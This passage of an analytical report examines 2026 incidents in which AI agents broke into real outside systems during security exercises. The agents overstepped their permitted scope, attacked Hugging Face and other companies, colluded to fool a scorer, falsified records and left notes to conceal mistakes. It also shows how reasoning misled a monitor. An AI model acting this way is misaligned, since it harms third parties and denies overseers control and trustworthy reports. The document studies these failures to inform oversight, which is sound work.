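The 16,000 queries averaged about one every eight minutes over three months, so the methods were probably more of a problem than the volume. Alex Stamos, a security expert who teaches at Stanford, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the activity bordered on hacking but was mostly very aggressive automated downloading. Geekweek's account mentions no stolen secrets or lasting damage. OpenAI said most of the cases it had reviewed involved routine searches for information, though some of the activity could have interfered with outside services.

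An overseer who looked only at the agents' task would have seen a request for trade data. It is harder to tell whether the agents were trying to do what OpenAI wanted, because the account quotes none of their reasoning. If they took the filter for a technical fault, they were overzealous and mistaken. If they understood that it was meant to limit them, they were ignoring the wishes of the site's owners, and probably OpenAI's too. In other cases Geekweek mentions, agents made up email addresses and declared that they weren't bots, which is hard to do by mistake. A monitor that checked whether the agents were authorized to act could have stopped them without determining their intent, and a court applying an objective standard wouldn't need to determine it either.

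### Practice attacks on real companies

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open.

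| Model | Damage | What it wrote about its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information | They were part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user records and deleted an account | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside systems and downloaded files | They were other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company |
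| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | They were simulated, apart from brief doubts |

In the Opus 4.6 incident in January, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, realized that the exercise was now impossible, and tried to end it. The command failed because of another configuration mistake, and the model tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways to reach the target and got into an unrelated organisation's machine. It stopped only when it had used up its budget.

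Of the four incidents, this one looks most like an honest mistake. It began with an accident, and the model tried eight times to give up, so it doesn't seem to have been determined to break into things. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning steps, and it never called them simulated. But in about 1 per cent of the steps it raised the possibility that the machines belonged to somebody else, and it didn't ask in any step whether it was allowed to attack them. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the other three.

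Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing for a long time to break into a fictional company's system, it found a real company with nearly the same name. Its reasoning mentioned "real app users", so it evidently didn't think the company was fictional. Anthropic later replayed the record and questioned the model at various points. The model said that the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it had authorization 75 per cent of the time. When asked who had given the authorization, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had none.

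Anthropic also edited the record to see what would change the model's behavior, much as Ward and colleagues had proposed for testing intentions. Without edits, the model engaged with the company's site in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding evidence that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and in most of those replays the model only read the site. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. So Opus 4.7 usually respected a lack of permission when someone pointed it out, but it raised the question of permission in its own reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

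The internal research model took more care. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica and attacked several outside systems. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Even if a good aim corrected the model's false belief in the original run, it did not do so reliably. A much simpler change to the instructions worked better. When they allowed the model to abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Like Opus 4.6, it had looked for new targets after its exercise became impossible and it had no working way to quit.

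### When better evidence does not change the plan

Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious software package. Early on, it wrote that a website's defenses suggested it was on the real internet, and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and not okay. In the same reasoning, it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It published the package more than a thousand actions later. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking new software. The site that hosted the package removed it within an hour.

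When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. Anthropic then replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before.

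The AI system avoided its original route only when it was told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

The factory system that wrongly thought the well was safe would have changed its plan as soon as somebody mentioned the risk, but a mention of the risk was usually not enough to make Mythos 5 change its plan. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. Its plan seems to have partly shaped its stated belief, in which case correcting the belief might not have fixed much.

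Anthropic blames the incidents on two faults, which it found to varying degrees. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if this could do harm. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 explicitly knew that its reasoning was misleading, and could not identify a single cause in its training.

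A model can also become less likely to respect limits during a run. In another set of replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to leave alone any system its task didn't name. The model stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since. An overseer who checked the model's attitude to limits at the start of a run would have learned little about what it would do a thousand actions later.

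Anthropic then tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the incident. This monitor is an AI model that reads records afterwards and looks for sabotage or unusual recklessness. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. In the internal research model's case, however, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was doing. An overseer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate anything flagged in either run, though this would produce more false alarms.

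### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security exercises ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also attacked one other company's service and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

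OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the exercises. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, and says the model mainly responsible was a prototype it never meant to release. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

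Early accounts made the agents sound fairly innocent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had denied any malicious intent, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a fuller account. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of individual agents.

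OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Some had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out a shortcut that gave them the answers to their exercises. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who hadn't solved the exercise in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a check that didn't exist. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and 89 hoped to find solutions or other agents' work. (An AI model sorted these motives, and METR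 had no time to check its work in detail.)

Agents joined the attack after writing that the user had authorized them to attack only the practice target, so they weren't aligned in Christiano's sense. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Because these agents lacked good intent, the attack isn't a counterexample to the claim that a system trying to help is safe enough.

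The attack on Hugging Face shows that testing only for hostility is not enough, because the agents mostly wanted to pass an exercise and some showed restraint. One refused to join the attack. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but went on investigating them. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. METR found that such concerns only rarely made much difference. Its search found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none of those did.

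The agents were also generous to one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and some took risks that would probably make them fail so that others could learn from the result. One thought that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to agents with their own deadlines. They were helping each other against the wishes of the people they worked for, though an overseer who tested them for kindness might have been impressed.

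The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, treats the incident as a warning about more capable systems in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel says that greater ability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it says that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

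OpenAI had seen some effects of its agents' behavior before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier run of the same kind of exercise. The staff on call investigated and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and made it unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weakness it had found, then resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

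So watching for harmful effects isn't enough if nobody understands what they mean. But harmful effects can justify stopping an agent whose aims are unknown. For example, Hugging Face shut the attackers out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI told it where they had come from.

### How much written reasoning proves

In July, Anthropic said its first three incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said. Models don't write down everything that influences them, and their answers to later questions can depend on the wording. In replays, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked normally and 27 per cent when told its answer was a private note.

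Anthropic also used a tool that turns the models' internal activity into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of those the tool produced a description of the surroundings as real. This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

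METR's three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The records also had gaps, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them to practice fooling the scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs that any agent wanted to hide its actions from people.

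Even so, some of the agents' reasoning is better evidence than the rest. An agent that thought the attack on Hugging Face was part of its exercise would have had little reason to write that the attack was out of scope. The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their thoughts, so they had less reason to disguise them. Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real deserves less trust, because the model needed it to justify carrying on. An admission shows that an agent could state the rule, but it doesn't prove why the agent broke it.

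Incident records can also show bad aims where little harm followed. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to its future self during training. The model told itself to conceal mistakes, and in one note it wrote, "Be transparent only if asked." An unreleased version of another OpenAI model, Astra, left notes on 27 occasions telling itself not to be subservient to people. Forlini considers none of the six incidents as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

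Judged by the damage they did, the early version of Opus 4.6, which kept trying to give up, would rank as worse than the model that wrote notes telling itself to hide its mistakes. But the notes seem more worrying as a sign of what a model will do next. This supports Großmann's objection to judging a system's alignment by its results.

### How common is this?

The public knows about these cases because a company, a victim or an outside investigator disclosed them. OpenAI now has a framework for reporting such behavior, but it is voluntary. Forlini notes that researchers and journalists had reported some incidents before the company did. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, though its review is not finished.

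Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January incident. A later search covered about 481 million and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 of the records in the first search. That rate is a poor guide to how often a model does harm when tempted, because most of the runs searched probably never presented the same temptation. When Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model couldn't solve within the rules, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent.

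These figures may be too high, because the AI that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model also correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic says such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Tests before release had found related problems, but hadn't revealed how serious they could become. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but suspected that similar behaviors remained undetected. Two months before the March review, an early version of the model had broken into an outside organisation's machine without anybody noticing. The break-in supports METR's suspicion, though it was far from a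 catastrophe and so doesn't refute the risk estimate.

Anthropic had also judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be reckless in how it searched for users' credentials. Anthropic regards the 2026 incidents as more severe examples of known faults, and says they have changed its view of how much damage those faults can do. How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do and which systems it can reach, as well as on its character.

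### Reconstructing the plans afterwards

No person could have followed the whole Hugging Face attack as it happened. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, roughly one every six seconds. METR could reconstruct much of the attack only afterwards, using AI analysis that would have cost about $400,000 if OpenAI hadn't provided it free.

But people could eventually understand these plans. A security expert would recognize the aim of fooling a scorer and most of the steps the agents took towards it. Anthropic could check Mythos 5's claims about a simulation because it knew the internet was real. The agents also did their damage within hours or days. Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in until August, but once it found the record, it could see which systems the model had entered.

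If an AI system chose a drug molecule for reasons no one understood, and the drug harmed people ten years after its release, investigators would have much less to go on. Even with every word of the system's reasoning, they might be unable to tell whether it had overlooked the danger, explained it away or known about it all along.
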